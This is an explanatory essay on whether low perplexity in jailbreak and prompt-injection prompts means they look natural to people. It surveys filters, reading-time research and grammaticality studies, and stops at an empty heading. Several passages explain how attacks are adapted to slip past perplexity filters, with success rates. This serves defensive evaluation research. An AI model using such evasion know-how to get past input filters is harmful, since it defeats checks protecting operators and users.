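# Does low perplexity mean that an adversarial prompt looks natural to people?

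## What perplexity measures and what "natural" can mean

An adversarial prompt is an input written by a person or computed by a program to make a language model behave in a way its operators meant to prevent. People call it a jailbreak if it gets past the model's safety training, and an indirect prompt injection if it sits inside an email or web page that the model reads on a user's behalf. Papers that introduce such attacks often report the prompts' perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts the text well, and cite a low value as evidence that the attack reads like ordinary language and would go unnoticed. This inference from a model's predictions to a person's impression is an empirical claim, and testing it requires some definitions.

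### Two kinds of adversarial prompt

*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the usual division of jailbreaks into token-level and prompt-level attacks. Token-level attacks search over tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes as units. People or other language models write prompt-level attacks, which work through instructions and meaning.

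A token-level attack typically produces an optimised suffix, a string that an automated search finds and the attacker appends to a request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) set out a search that changes only the appended tokens and looks for one suffix that works on any request. Early suffixes were unreadable. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, described the usual output of unconstrained searches as "gibberish strings that are hard to interpret".

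A semantic jailbreak is ordinary language, such as a story or a role for the model to play, with no such string in it. The harmful intent lies in the meaning of the whole text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of six defences, calls a prompt semantic if it is fluent language with perplexity in the range of ordinary text and contains no short stretch whose removal would make the attack fail. Finding that semantic jailbreaks have ordinary perplexity is therefore circular, and it doesn't show how natural they look to people.

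The line between the two kinds is also unclear. Pratap and colleagues classify attacks in which one language model rewrites prompts to use against another as conventional, and say that conventional attacks produce strings with "anomalous statistics". But *OpenRT* (2026), a toolkit for running 37 attack methods, reports a perplexity of about 24 for one such attack, which is unremarkable. Some automated searches also now aim for readable output from the start. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) uses a text-generating model to propose candidates, and the resulting prompts have perplexities far closer to those of natural text than a random baseline's prompts do.

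Perplexity matters to defenders because it makes gibberish easy to catch. A perplexity filter blocks or flags inputs whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, and it needs no knowledge of the particular attack. It may not even need extra computation, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), since a model already computes the necessary probabilities as it runs. Attackers therefore want text that gets past the filter, and perhaps past a human reader too.

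How often people look at prompts is debatable. Jain and colleagues argued that people do not check the inputs of language models and that "there is little value in making attacks invisible". That seems right for someone typing into a chat window on their own account. The argument is weaker for an injection in an email, which the mailbox owner can read, or for logs that a security team reviews after an incident.

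### Surprisal, perplexity and windows

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

$$s(x_i) = -\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

*Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) uses base-2 logarithms to measure surprisal in bits. The examples here use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. A token with a model probability of 1 in 20 has a surprisal of about 3 nats, and a token with a probability of 1 in 3,000 has a surprisal of about 8.

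Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. For a text of *n* tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i)\right)$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, explain perplexity as a weighted average of the number of choices open at each step. They illustrate it with a language of three colour words and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on this text. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89.

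Because perplexity is based on an average, a long ordinary passage can hide a short strange one. Suppose the first 90 tokens of an invented 100-token prompt average 3 nats and the last ten average 8. Measured separately, the two parts would have perplexities of about 20 and 2,981. The whole prompt averages (90 × 3 + 10 × 8) / 100 = 3.5 nats, which gives a perplexity of about 33. A filter with a threshold of 100 would block the last ten tokens on their own but pass the whole prompt. A person who read to the end would see ordinary text followed by junk.

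Windowed perplexity is the usual answer to this. The filter computes perplexity over every stretch of *w* tokens and keeps the highest value:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_w(x) = \max_{k}\ \exp\left(\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=k}^{k+w-1} s(x_i)\right)$$

In the invented prompt the outcome depends heavily on the length of the window:

| Window length | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 2,981 |
| 20 tokens | 245 |
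| 50 tokens | 55 |
| 100 tokens (the whole prompt) | 33 |

Implementations differ in how they place the windows. Jain and colleagues cut the text into consecutive chunks of ten tokens, while *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) slides a ten-token window along it. With fixed chunks, a boundary can split the strange stretch in half, so that two chunks each hold five ordinary and five surprising tokens. The highest perplexity of any chunk then drops from 2,981 to 245.

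A drawback of taking the maximum is that one unusual stretch is enough to get a text flagged. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* notes that code, web addresses and mathematics may have high perplexity even when they are harmless, and warns that a single threshold and window length may not suit every topic. The paper predicts that the defence will work only against prompts that people cannot interpret.

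### Why values from different papers do not compare

A perplexity value depends on both the text and the scoring model, whose probabilities go into the formula. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on the same 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and scored the same test text with each. The model that ignored context gave a perplexity of 962, the one that used one preceding word gave 170, and the one that used two gave 109.

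Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same total surprisal, 300 nats, to a passage of 400 characters. The perplexity is about 20 for a model that splits the passage into 100 tokens and about 55 for one that splits it into 75. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives this as a reason why models are hard to compare. *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020) adds that a model with a larger vocabulary tends to give each word a smaller probability. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit many kinds of text, therefore recommends dividing total surprisal by the number of bytes when vocabularies differ. Dividing by the number of characters has a similar effect, and in this example it gives both models a per-character perplexity of about 2.1.

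Perplexity also depends on the context that precedes each token. *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a page in Hugging Face's software library documentation, reports two values for the same text and model. The perplexity is 19.44 when the text is split into separate blocks, and 16.44 when nearly every prediction has at least 512 earlier tokens as context. A similar choice affects the values in attack papers, because a suffix's perplexity can differ depending on whether it is scored alone or after the request it follows.

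Length may be the most awkward factor for prompts, because many are only a sentence or two long. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 large to score 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. Perplexity varied enormously among passages shorter than 25 tokens, mostly falling between 100 and 1,000, and became fairly steady only above 100 tokens. Two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately, and 60.6 when joined. Some of that drop presumably comes from context, since the first sentence helps the model predict the second. Even deleting the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169.3 to 279.5, though a few extreme passages strongly affect both averages.

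Attack papers use very different perplexity cut-offs. *OpenRT*, scoring with the model Qwen3-32B, rates a perplexity below 10 as high stealthiness and anything above 30 as low. *One Leak Away* (2025) treats every prompt below 150 as linguistically natural. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) sets its threshold at 38,276, for windows of eight tokens under a model that considers only one preceding token at a time. A prompt with a perplexity of 100 would be conspicuous by the *OpenRT* standard and natural by that of *One Leak Away*, but without a common scoring procedure we cannot tell whether the two standards disagree. It is much safer to use perplexity to rank attacks within one paper, with one scoring model and prompts of similar length.

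### Five properties under one word

Boreiko and colleagues, listing what attack papers report, write "fluency (aka readability, stealthiness, human-likeness)". It is a fair picture of how the literature talks. At least five properties go by the name of naturalness:

- A text can be probable to a model, which is what low perplexity means.
- It can be grammatical, meaning that it obeys the rules of the language.
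- It can be fluent. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) asked people to judge fluency as the "ease and clarity" with which they could read and understand a text.
- It can be unsuspicious, so that a reader has no strong belief that someone altered it or that a machine produced it for some purpose.
- It can pass an automatic filter, whatever that filter computes.

Linguists also use the term acceptability for how well-formed or natural a sentence sounds to speakers. Grammar is one of several things that affect it.

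A sentence can keep its grammar and meaning and still look altered to a reader. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of changing the opening of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 to "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" The line is easy to read, but a reader may well suspect tampering because "gonna" and "thee" belong to different centuries. Morris and colleagues add that suspicion depends on the setting, since a sentence that seems normal in a small child's homework might look odd in an academic paper.

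A sentence can also be hard to read without looking suspicious. Futrell and colleagues use the sentence "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle." It is grammatical, but most readers will take the vet to be the one scratched and have to start again when they reach "took off". They will probably blame a missing comma rather than suspect an attack. In this case the models had difficulty at the same place as people do, with higher surprisal at "took off" than when the comma was there.

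Repetition that a reader would notice at once can lower perplexity. Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each of their Wikipedia passages twelve times, and average perplexity fell from 412 to below 5, because a model predicts a repeated phrase easily once it has appeared. This is one reason not to rely on low perplexity alone. *How Toxic Can You Get?* holds that perplexity indicates fluency when it is both low and close to the value for human reference text.

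Code is a harder case. *OpenRT* gives a perplexity of 5.43 to an attack that recasts a harmful request as a programming task, and places it among "fluent prompts closely resembling natural language". Such a prompt may look normal to a programmer in a coding tool and strange in a customer-service chat, but its perplexity is the same in both. The result also seems to conflict with the warning in the Gemini work that code may have high perplexity, probably because scoring models differ in how well they predict code.

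### The proxy claim in three parts

*Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) contains the whole inference in a few lines. Its authors scored their prompts with GPT-2 and found values of the same order of magnitude as those of hand-written prompts. From this they concluded that the prompts were highly natural, that they would get past perplexity filters, and that they would escape detection in security audits. Those conclusions correspond to three separate claims:

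1. Low perplexity predicts that people will rate a text as fluent.
2. Low perplexity predicts that a human reviewer will not flag it.
3. Low perplexity predicts that an automatic filter will not flag it.

Testing whether people find low-perplexity prompts fluent requires human ratings. *How Toxic Can You Get?* collected ratings from 81 assessors, who compared prompts in pairs. *One Leak Away* explicitly uses perplexity in place of human judgements, so it assumes that the two agree and cannot be evidence that they do.

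A test of the claim about reviewers has to ask people which texts look like attacks and include innocent texts among them. Without innocent texts, the test can't measure the false positive rate (the share of innocent texts wrongly flagged), and a reviewer who flags everything appears perfect. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* tested the same kinds of attack separately with windowed perplexity and human inspection. Its 16 annotators had expertise in the field and knew what attacks to expect, which makes them a more demanding audience than ordinary users. However, they judged model responses rather than prompts.

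The claim about filters is almost true by construction if the filter uses the same scoring model and averages over the whole text. It becomes a real prediction when the filter uses another model, scores the text in windows, or does not compute perplexity. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* tests the claim directly. It sets a perplexity filter to wrongly flag 1% or 5% of 735 real user prompts, then runs its attacks through that filter and through two guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise harmful or manipulative input.

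Researchers disagree about whether low perplexity means that text looks natural to people. Some consider it a good enough stand-in, because models learn from human writing and the text they predict well is mostly text that people find normal. Others think perplexity measures something else, because length, repetition and rare words affect it differently from how they affect human judgement. A third group thinks perplexity is a useful guide to naturalness if researchers first correct it for those influences.

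## The case for treating low perplexity as a sign of naturalness

One argument for treating low perplexity as a sign of naturalness comes from research on reading. Readers slow down at words they did not expect, and the slowdown increases with the word's surprisal. Since perplexity is calculated from average surprisal, people should be able to read a low-perplexity text smoothly.

### Surprisal theory

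Surprisal theory comes from the linguists John Hale (2001) and Roger Levy (2008). According to the theory, a reader midway through a sentence weighs many possible interpretations, some more probable than others. Each new word rules out some interpretations, and the reader redistributes belief among the rest. The more belief the reader has to move, the more effort the word takes.

The size of this update equals the word's surprisal. Suppose the interpretations compatible with the next word had a combined probability of 1 in 20 before it appeared. Afterwards their probabilities must sum to 1, so each becomes 20 times as probable. The standard measure of such a change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of that factor. Here it is log 20, or about 3 nats, which is also the word's surprisal.

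The theory also explains how one number could register many kinds of oddness. Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, describe word probability as a "causal bottleneck" through which expectations about grammar, meaning and situation all act. They compare "After the show, a performer who had really impressed the audience bowed" with "After the show, a performer bowed who had really impressed the audience." People read "who" faster in the first sentence. Its probability is the product of two terms:

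$$P(\text{who}\mid C) = P(\text{relative clause}\mid C)\times P(\text{who}\mid \text{relative clause}, C)$$

Here *C* is the preceding context. The second term is roughly the same in both sentences, so the rarer grammatical construction lowers the probability of the word itself. If this holds generally, scoring text with a model requires no separate test for grammar or sense, because a fault of either kind will make some word improbable.

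Language models pick up some of this structure. Futrell and colleagues treated a model's surprisal as the analogue of human reading time. They changed the verb in their sentence about the dog and the vet from "scratched" to "struggled", which cannot take a direct object, so the misreading should be less likely. After this change, the two models with large training sets showed a smaller jump in surprisal at "took off", but two models trained on about a million words showed no reliable difference.

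### What reading times show

Because surprisal is a logarithm, the theory implies that every tenfold drop in a word's probability should add the same amount of reading time. The main rival account is that the relation is linear. A reader who guesses the next word saves time whenever the guess is right, so the average saving is proportional to the word's probability. *Prediction in reading*, a review of the field, explains that the logarithmic account, unlike the linear one, depends on the ratio between probabilities, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.1 has the same effect as a rise from 0.5 to 1.

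The choice between the curves matters for adversarial prompts. Good prose contains plenty of words with a probability of 1 in 100, while gibberish contains tokens with a probability of 1 in 100,000 or less. On the linear account, prediction barely helps a reader with either, so both should be about equally hard to read. Perplexity would then exaggerate the difference between them.

Smith and Levy tested the shape of the curve on two sets of reading times. The first came from tracking the eyes of ten people as they each read 51,502 words of British newspaper text. For the second, 35 undergraduates each read an average of 3,912 words in passages from a collection of American English, pressing a button to reveal each word. Smith and Levy estimated every word's probability with a model that mainly used the two preceding words, and controlled for word length, frequency and position in the text.

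In both data sets, reading time varied with the logarithm of a word's probability, from near certainty down to one in a million. A drop from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 slowed readers as much as a drop from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. Nine of the ten people in the eye-tracking study showed the effect individually. In that study, the delay began on the improbable word and continued onto the next. In the button-pressing task, it began one word late and lasted for three words. Smith and Levy concluded that expectedness is a matter of degree.

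They also offered a reason why the curve should be logarithmic. Suppose that readers process a word in many small fragments, and that less predictable fragments take longer. The fragments' probabilities multiply to give the word's probability, while their processing times add up. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total time approaches a logarithmic curve as the number of fragments grows, almost regardless of how probability affects the time spent on a single fragment.

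For example, suppose the difficulty of a fragment with probability *p* is 1 − *p*, which is linear. If each word is a single fragment, a one-in-a-million word is only 1% more difficult than a one-in-a-hundred word. If each word consists of 100 equally probable fragments, their total difficulties are 12.9 and 4.5 respectively, a ratio of 2.9, close to the 3 that an exact logarithm would give.

The finding has held up on much more data. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, analysed six English datasets with over 2.2 million data points, using probabilities from five language models. They fitted curves of different shapes and compared how well each predicted reading times not used in the fitting. The curve that was linear in probability did worse than every curve based on surprisal. It implies that reading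 time stops rising at a surprisal of about 4 nats, or a probability of 2%, but the data showed no such plateau.

Brothers and Kuperberg (2021), however, found a linear effect of word predictability in a large button-pressing study, using sentences they had written to control for other influences. FORRT's *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one attempt to repeat it. Buggy and colleagues (2026) tracked readers' eye movements on the same sentences and found clear evidence for a logarithmic effect. Shain and colleagues had already reanalysed the 2021 data using probabilities from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and also found more support for a logarithmic curve. The logarithmic account currently looks much stronger.

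### From reading time to noticing

If reading time rises in a straight line with surprisal, perplexity has a direct interpretation. Let each nat of surprisal cost the reader *c* milliseconds. The extra time that a text of *n* tokens takes is then:

$$c\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i) = c\,n\,\log \mathrm{PPL}(x)$$

The logarithm of perplexity is therefore proportional to the average delay per token. Going from a perplexity of 20 to 40 should slow a reader as much per token as going from 2,000 to 4,000. This is probably the best theoretical argument for using perplexity, but it would fail if the linear account were right.

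The argument is weaker as a claim about what readers notice. Even for one-in-a-million words, the total delay in Smith and Levy's data was less than a tenth of a second, which readers may not be aware of. The tasks timed people reading ordinary published prose and did not ask them whether anything looked wrong. Most disturbances this small presumably raise no suspicion, since newspapers are full of mildly unexpected words, though a defender of perplexity can reasonably reply that a word has to disturb reading before it can seem odd.

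The equation also doesn't account for where the surprise falls. Under it, the invented 100-token prompt that ends in ten tokens of junk should take no longer to read than one with the same total surprisal spread evenly, but a reader would surely be more likely to notice the junk. Windowed perplexity deals with this case, but its support comes from common sense about conspicuous passages, not from the reading-time curve.

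Shain and colleagues are cautious about inferring opinions from reading times. They note that the relation between effort during reading and judgements made afterwards "is currently poorly understood". They also accept that factors other than surprisal affect how hard a text is to read.

### The practical argument

Even people who doubt that perplexity captures everything about naturalness may prefer it to human ratings. To collect ratings, researchers have to recruit people, write instructions that they will all understand in the same way, and get several ratings of each prompt to average out disagreement. They also have to ask the raters to read requests for violent or abusive material. Each new attack method produces more prompts to rate, and ratings from a different group of people may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

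A scoring model gives the same value each time for the same text and settings, and it can score far more text than human raters can. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, used 5,000 ordinary user requests to calibrate a perplexity filter for each of four models. This required 20,000 scores before any attack was evaluated, and collecting that many human ratings would be a large study.

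Psychologists also have to choose between human responses and language models when they measure how predictable a word is. Their traditional method is the cloze task, in which people read the start of a sentence and supply the next word. Over 90% of people continue "The children went outside to" with "play". The task works well for predictable words like this, but it is nearly useless for improbable ones because hardly anyone produces them. Shain and colleagues estimate that it would take millions of responses per context to match the precision of a language model.

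One of their six datasets had cloze responses for every word, which allowed a direct comparison. Surprisal from GPT-2 predicted reading times better than surprisal from those human responses on every measure, and significantly better on two. A model can therefore predict reading times better than a small sample of readers can, although the much larger GPT-3 did worse than GPT-2. Smith and Levy give a reason to expect some agreement between models and people. A model and a brain that are both adapted to predict the same language accurately should arrive at similar probabilities.

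The comparison supports automated measurement, but it covers only the prediction of reading times. It did not include a test of GPT-2 against people at judging whether a text is natural.

### How attack papers use the measure

*One Leak Away* states the practical view most clearly. It scores prompts automatically "rather than relying on human judgments", on the grounds that perplexity is "widely used as a proxy for distributional naturalness and fluency in prior work". It averages the perplexity of prompts written for 100 harmful requests, using Llama2-7b-chat to score them all. Prompts from the paper's own method fall below its cut-off of 150.

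The paper words its claim more carefully than the cut-off suggests, limiting it to "surface-level linguistic structure" and describing prompts as natural under its own evaluation protocol. It then argues that, in practice, irregular prompts may be easier to detect or filter.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OrchJail*, attack systems in which a language model plans a series of image-editing steps. They ask whether their prompts "remain fluent and human-readable", and their only quantitative measure of this is perplexity. Their prompts have an average perplexity between 35 and 42 on three target systems, against 46 to 59 for the next-best method and 797 to 1,215 for the worst. The paper also prints one example from each method, and the ranking looks sensible in these examples. The two methods with the highest perplexity produced invented or fused words, while the others produced ordinary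 sentences.

Other papers compare the perplexity of attacks with that of ordinary text instead of with a fixed number. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) finds that its prompts have perplexities similar to those of two collections of harmless prompts, and calls the attacks natural on this basis. In *Erased but Exploitable* (2026), which attacks image generators, the prompts have average perplexities of 569 to 653, far above the cut-off in *One Leak Away*. But its reference prompts average 505, so the paper concludes that the attack prompts are "fully readable and grammatically well-formed".

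| Paper | Average perplexity of its attack prompts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| *One Leak Away* | below 150 | a fixed cut-off of 150 |
| Chen and colleagues | 35 to 42 | four other attacks, averaging 46 to 1,215 |
| *Erased but Exploitable* | 569 to 653 | reference prompts, averaging 505 |
| *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* | 44 to 105 | a limit of 245 to 536 that 90% of user requests pass |

Comparing attacks with ordinary text is better than using a fixed cut-off, because it partly cancels out the effect of the scoring model. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* shows how large that effect can be. For the same 5,000 user requests, the 90th-percentile perplexity is 245 under Mistral-7B and 536 under Qwen2.5-7B.

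However, the comparison depends on the quality of the reference text. *Erased but Exploitable* also reports that an automatic gibberish detector flagged 51% of the reference prompts but only 26% to 33% of the attack prompts. The paper presents this as further evidence that the attack prompts are readable, but it could equally mean that the reference prompts are a poor example of natural language, or that the detector does not work well on the short descriptions people give to image generators.

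Perplexity rankings seem more consistent between papers than perplexity values. Ring-A-Bell, an older attack on image generators, has an average perplexity of 4,736 in *Erased but Exploitable* and at most 1,215 in the work of Chen and colleagues, but it ranks last in both. The two papers used different prompts, so this is not a clean test, but it is roughly what we would expect if low perplexity were a sign of naturalness.

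### The n-gram threat model

Boreiko and colleagues used perplexity to set a limit on every attack, instead of just reporting it afterward. The limit is part of their threat model, which states what an attacker may do. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers usually allow the attacker to change each pixel only slightly, so that people cannot see the difference. Boreiko and colleagues wanted a similar shared limit for text, so they required prompts to be reasonably likely to occur in real writing.

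Their scoring model is about as simple as a language model can be. It estimates the probability of a token from the single token before it, by counting pairs in a collection of a trillion tokens:

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

*C* is how many times a token or pair occurs. Adding one to the count of every pair gives unseen pairs a very low probability instead of zero. The collection includes books, web pages, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code. A window of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is the geometric mean of their inverse probabilities. A prompt breaks the limit if the perplexity of any window exceeds the threshold.

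They set the threshold so that 99.9% of real text held back from the counting would pass, and it also passed 99.9% of the prompts in a separate set of instructions. The threshold is equivalent to an average surprisal of about 10.6 nats per token. It is deliberately loose, to exclude only text that almost never occurs.

The authors give four reasons for preferring pair counts to a neural scoring model:

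- **Comparability.** Many filters use the perplexity that the attacked model itself assigns to a prompt. That changes the limit with every target, whereas pair counts stay the same.
- **Interpretability.** Anyone can look up which pairs made a prompt improbable. On one model, for example, suffixes from a gradient-guided search used far more pairs typical of Reddit than the collection as a whole does.
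- **Robustness.** A neural scoring model can itself be fooled by adversarial text.
- **Cost.** Scoring a prompt takes only a table lookup and no graphics processor.

They also argue that filtering by a neural model's perplexity gives a "false sense" of robustness, because it makes attacks take more computation to find without making them less successful. On 50 harmful requests to Llama2-7b, their strongest attack succeeded 62% of the time under both the pair-count limit and a limit based on Llama2-7b's own perplexity, but it used about 4.5 times as much computation under the perplexity limit. A defender might answer that requiring more computation still helps, since real attackers have limited budgets.

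The main experiment covered five attacks, ten models and 300 harmful requests. Without adaptation, the limit stopped the two attacks that search for suffixes almost completely. The authors then adapted each attack to respect the limit and measured success again:

| Attack | Average success without the limit | Average success when adapted to it |
|---|---|---|
| Random search for a suffix | 89% | 82% |
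| Gradient-guided search for a suffix | 28% | 24% |
| Genetic search for a fluent prompt | 22% | 19% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 13% | 13% |
| Beam search for a fluent suffix | 10% | 10% |

Attacks that had produced gibberish thus still outperformed those designed for fluency, even when all five had to meet the same perplexity threshold. A stricter threshold was more effective, though it would also reject about 5% of ordinary text. Under that threshold, the random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama2-7b.

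On Llama2-7b, the suffixes from the adapted random search used more common pairs and rarely used any that were absent from the collection. Boreiko and colleagues describe these pairs as "more aligned with the natural distribution of the text". This is true of the pairs, but common pairs do not necessarily make a sentence. In the invented example "I went to the end of the day I was a lot of people", every word follows the one before it quite normally, but the whole makes no sense. In the study's human evaluation, two people labelled 2,000 model responses as harmful or harmless, but they did not rate the prompts.

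The pair counts also measure naturalness against one collection of mostly English text. When the authors translated their 300 English requests, the limit rejected 68.7% of the Finnish versions and 29% of the German ones, compared with 0.3% of the originals. A Finnish reader would presumably find most of the Finnish requests normal in form.

### What the view has to show

Prose looks more natural than gibberish, and perplexity separates the two easily. Papers that use perplexity to rank readable attacks also need it to track differences in naturalness among them. In the results of Chen and colleagues, three methods that rewrite prompts with a language model have average perplexities of about 36, 46 and 66 on the first target system. If perplexity measures naturalness, people should find the prompts natural in that order. A weaker claim is that all text below some perplexity limit is natural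 enough, and that differences below the limit aren't meaningful. Reading-time research gives the stronger claim some support, because surprisal predicted reading effort even though all the passages were fluent. But that research measured delays at individual words, and a reader's opinion of a whole prompt may depend on other things.

The link between low perplexity and naturalness must also hold when attackers optimise for low perplexity. Newspaper writers do not choose words to lower their text's perplexity under GPT-2, so when it is low, the usual reason is that the text is easy to follow. An automated search rewarded for low perplexity need not produce readable text. Boreiko and colleagues report that their pair-count perplexity is an upper bound on Llama2-7b's perplexity in practice, but they exclude prompts they had optimised against pair counts alone. If two language models can assign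 such prompts very different perplexities, a model's perplexity can also differ from a person's judgement of naturalness. A defender of perplexity therefore has to predict that people would find the adapted suffixes more natural than the original gibberish, and about as natural as ordinary text with the same perplexity.

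## The case that model probability is not human acceptability

Smith and Levy called word probability a bottleneck because grammar, meaning and situation all affect reading through it. You cannot tell from a word's surprisal which of these factors raised it, and this is a disadvantage when predicting whether people will find a text natural.

A word can be improbable because it is rare, breaks a rule of grammar, describes something implausible, or gives new information. Suppose a shop receives messages from four customers. One asks about an "escritoire", one writes "I wants a refund", one reports that a parcel arrived by canoe, and one gives an unusual surname. All four messages could have the same perplexity, but a member of staff might look up the escritoire, overlook the grammar, wonder about the canoe and copy down the surname.

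### Four ways to change an ending

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested whether surprisal separates these causes. They took 50 ordinary sentences and changed the ending of each in four ways:

| Type of ending | "John was craving a glass of..." |
|---|---|
| Original | cold water |
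| Less common but normal | cold beer |
| Ungrammatical | water cold |
| Pragmatically odd (possible but strange) | cold tears |
| Semantically odd (incompatible with the rest of the sentence) | cold laptops |

The team calculated the total surprisal of every sentence under eight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They subtracted the surprisal of the original sentence from that of each changed version. If probability were a good guide to grammar, the ungrammatical endings should have raised surprisal the most.

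All three kinds of faulty ending had much higher surprisal than the less common endings on every model. But the ungrammatical endings were statistically indistinguishable from the pragmatically odd ones on seven of the eight models, and on the eighth, a DeepSeek model, the pragmatically odd endings had higher surprisal. Semantically odd endings had higher surprisal than ungrammatical ones on all eight models, by an average of 2.3 to 4.7 bits. The values for the different types also overlapped heavily, so no cut-off would have separated the ungrammatical sentences from the rest.

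The grammar test was narrow because every ungrammatical sentence had the same fault, an adjective after its noun. That order is normal in Spanish and other Romance languages, and Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that training on those languages may have affected the results. They also found no significant difference between the common and less common endings, but this is weak evidence about rare words, since "beer" is not rare.

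The study shows that different faults can have similar surprisal. It did not collect human ratings, so it does not show that people react to these faults differently, but that seems a safe assumption for these examples. "Cold tears" could come from a song, while "a glass of water cold" looks like a slip or a learner's English.

A person may notice a single absurd word at once, whatever is wrong with it, but the word barely changes the perplexity of a long prompt. The smallest average effect of a faulty ending in the study was about 8 bits of surprisal. An extra 8 bits multiplies the perplexity of a ten-token sentence by 1.7, but raises the perplexity of a 100-token prompt by only 6%.

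### Message and form

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why such overlap should occur even if a model has learned grammar well. In their account, a sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to want to express its message, and on whether they express it correctly:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m}\sum_{g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

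Here *m* is a message and *g* records whether the speaker followed the rules of grammar. The sum covers every message that the sentence *s* might have been meant to express. If errors are rare, and under some further simplifying assumptions, the formula reduces to two approximations, one for a grammatical sentence *s* and one for a version *s′* with a single error:

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m) \qquad\qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m) - k$$

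The constant *k* measures how much the error lowers a sentence's probability. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the message's probability and leaves *k*, so comparing two versions of the same sentence is a fair test of grammar. If the sentences express different messages, the difference between the messages' probabilities also remains, and it may be much larger than *k*. For example, suppose an error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable, and one message is 10,000 times more common than another. The common message with the error is then ten times more probable than the uncommon message without it.

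Even with very short sentences, a model can assign a higher probability to an ungrammatical sentence than to a grammatical one. GPT-2 gives higher surprisal to "The moons emerge", which is grammatical, than to "The moon emerge", which is not, probably because people mostly talk about one moon.

The account also fits the results of Leivada and colleagues. "A glass of cold laptops" is grammatical, but hardly anyone has a reason to express that message, so Hu and colleagues would expect its low probability.

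They tested their account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Within a pair, the model gave the two versions related probabilities, as it should if both depend on a shared message. For two smaller sets, people had also rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. The difference in acceptability between the two versions correlated with the difference in log probability. In English, this correlation weakened as the meanings of the two versions grew further apart, but the Chinese data showed no clear trend.

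The models did less well when Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences and ignored the pairing. They measured separation with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores better than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. They tried five scores based on probability, some of which also corrected for word frequency, with two English-language models, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. The AUC never exceeded 0.75. One of the best scores was mean log probability, which ranks sentences exactly as perplexity does.

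By comparison, the models chose the grammatical version in about 80% of matched pairs, which is not much higher than 75%. But a decent average ranking is not enough for a filter. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.75, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of grammatical sentences would catch only about a quarter of the ungrammatical ones.

The two groups disagree about what language models have learned. Hu and colleagues hold that matched pairs can reveal what a model has learned about grammar. Leivada and colleagues reply that an experiment with only grammatical errors cannot show that high surprisal is specific to grammar, because it includes no other possible cause of high surprisal. They accept that models respond to ungrammatical text but deny that this proves the models have learned the rules.

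The two positions lead to the same conclusion about perplexity filters. A filter scores a single prompt without a correct version of the same message for comparison, so it cannot tell a strange request from a badly written one. A chemist's question about an obscure compound may have higher perplexity than a clumsy sentence about the weather, even though only the weather sentence sounds wrong.

Researchers who evaluate attacks have an advantage when an attack changes a few words of a harmless request. They can compare the perplexity of the two versions, which cancels out most of the message's effect on perplexity. This does not work for a semantic jailbreak that puts a request inside a new story, because the story changes the message.

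These experiments used subtle errors, such as one misplaced adjective, whereas an early optimised suffix contains dozens of improbable tokens. The evidence against perplexity is therefore strongest for readable attacks, where the differences in form are small but the differences in message may be large.

### Grammar inside the model

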